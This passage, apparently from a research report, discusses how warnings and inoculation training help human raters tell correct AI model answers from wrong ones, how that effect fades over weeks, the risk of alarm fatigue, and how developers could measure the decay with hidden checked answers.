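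Compared with the control group, the treated groups changed in the opposite direction from the Bad News ratings. After four weeks, inoculation's effect on d′ was 0.22 lower than at first (95% interval 0.11 to 0.33), while its effect on the criterion had hardly changed. Taken literally, this means that people lost the skill they had gained but stayed just as suspicious. But the main analysis found almost no gain in d′, so a drop of 0.22 would leave inoculated people with less skill than people who were never inoculated. The few experiments with a four-week test probably differed from the rest in some other way.

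Nobody yet knows whether sharper judgment or general distrust fades first, and a developer could easily misjudge which has faded. Suppose a lesson raises the d′ of the unwarned rater in the earlier illustration from 0.59 to 0.99, and the criterion from −0.55 to −0.15. A month later, one or both of these changes may have disappeared.

| Illustrative rater | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Correct choice between two answers |
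|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the lesson | 74% | 37% | 76% |
| Only the distrust has faded | 85% | 52% | 76% |
| Only the discrimination has faded | 67% | 44% | 66% |
| Both have faded | 80% | 60% | 66% |

The rater in the second row has kept everything useful from the warning, while the rater in the third row has kept only the suspicion. A developer who counted only approved wrong answers would wrongly conclude that the warning's effect had faded more in the second row than in the third.

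### A warning that raters see every day

The simplest way to stop raters from forgetting a warning is to show it beside every answer. This risks alarm fatigue, a term from hospitals, where staff who hear monitors sound all day for harmless reasons begin to respond slowly or not at all. Bo and colleagues doubted that their fixed reminder would keep working once people had seen it many times. Their participants answered only four questions, and those in Nahar and colleagues' experiment judged 18 answers, so neither experiment could show what happens after several thousand answers.

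Raters could stop responding to a warning because they no longer notice words that never change, or because they notice the words and reasonably conclude that they carry no information. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, a warning beside every answer is unnecessary for nine answers in ten and doesn't help the rater identify the wrong one.

A program that shows the warning only beside suspicious answers would do better, but its warnings also become less reliable as the model improves. Suppose it flags 40% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, it flags 40 wrong and 45 correct, so nearly half of its warnings are justified. If a better model gets only 20 wrong, the program flags 8 wrong and 49 correct, and about six out of seven warnings are false alarms. Raters might understandably learn to ignore the warnings, but that would be a mistake, because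 flagged answers would still be more likely to be wrong than unflagged ones.

Repeating a warning more often counters forgetting but risks alarm fatigue. One way to address both problems is to repeat the lesson in a new form. In the video experiment, a new video that explained the technique again worked better than a second showing of the original. Boredom with the original could be part of the reason, though people had evidently paid enough attention to do well on the quiz.

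Feedback on answers that experts have already checked is probably a better reminder than any notice. It gives raters a new example each time and shows them how well they judged it. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that such exercises helped people who had played inoculation games. As in the original training, the feedback should cover correct answers that raters rejected as well as wrong ones they approved.

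The text and the game lost their effect quickly, so the first feedback should come within days of the training. After that, the developer could give feedback less often to raters who keep doing well.

### Measuring the decay in raters at work

A developer can measure how fast the effect of a warning fades by mixing checked answers into raters' ordinary work without telling them which ones they are. In a laboratory, an extra test can renew the effect and distort the measurement. Raters judge answers all day, so a few more should make little difference, as long as they aren't told the results. The developer therefore needs separate sets of checked answers for measuring and for feedback.

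Some raters should get the lesson later than others, or not at all. Otherwise, a change in the model, the questions or the deadlines could look like forgetting. Training groups of raters in different weeks would let everyone get the lesson eventually.

The checked answers also need to be equally hard from week to week. Otherwise raters could seem to improve only because a set was easier, as may have happened in the later test of Go Viral! players. The easiest way to keep the difficulty equal is to prepare one large collection and give each rater the items in a different random order.

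Suppose 50 trained and 50 untrained raters each judge six checked answers a day, three correct and three wrong. In a five-day week, each group judges 750 correct and 750 wrong answers. If the raters resemble the unwarned rater in the illustration and their judgments are independent, the difference in d′ between the groups has a standard error of about 0.10. That is small enough to detect a gain of 0.4 in a single week, but detecting a drop in that gain to 0.2 would take several weeks of data. The real uncertainty would be somewhat larger because judgments by the same rater tend to be similar.

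The developer should follow the same raters throughout. In the three 2025 experiments that tested boosters, 47% to 60% of participants had dropped out by the 29-day test. If careless raters leave sooner than careful ones, the average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones will rise even if nobody remembers the lesson any better.

When raters choose between two answers, researchers can test which effects of the warning have faded by using the pairs suggested earlier, in which only one answer sounds confident. Raters who have forgotten the warning will gradually return to choosing the confident answer, whether or not it is correct. Raters who have kept only a dislike of confidence will still do well when the confident answer is wrong and badly when it is right.
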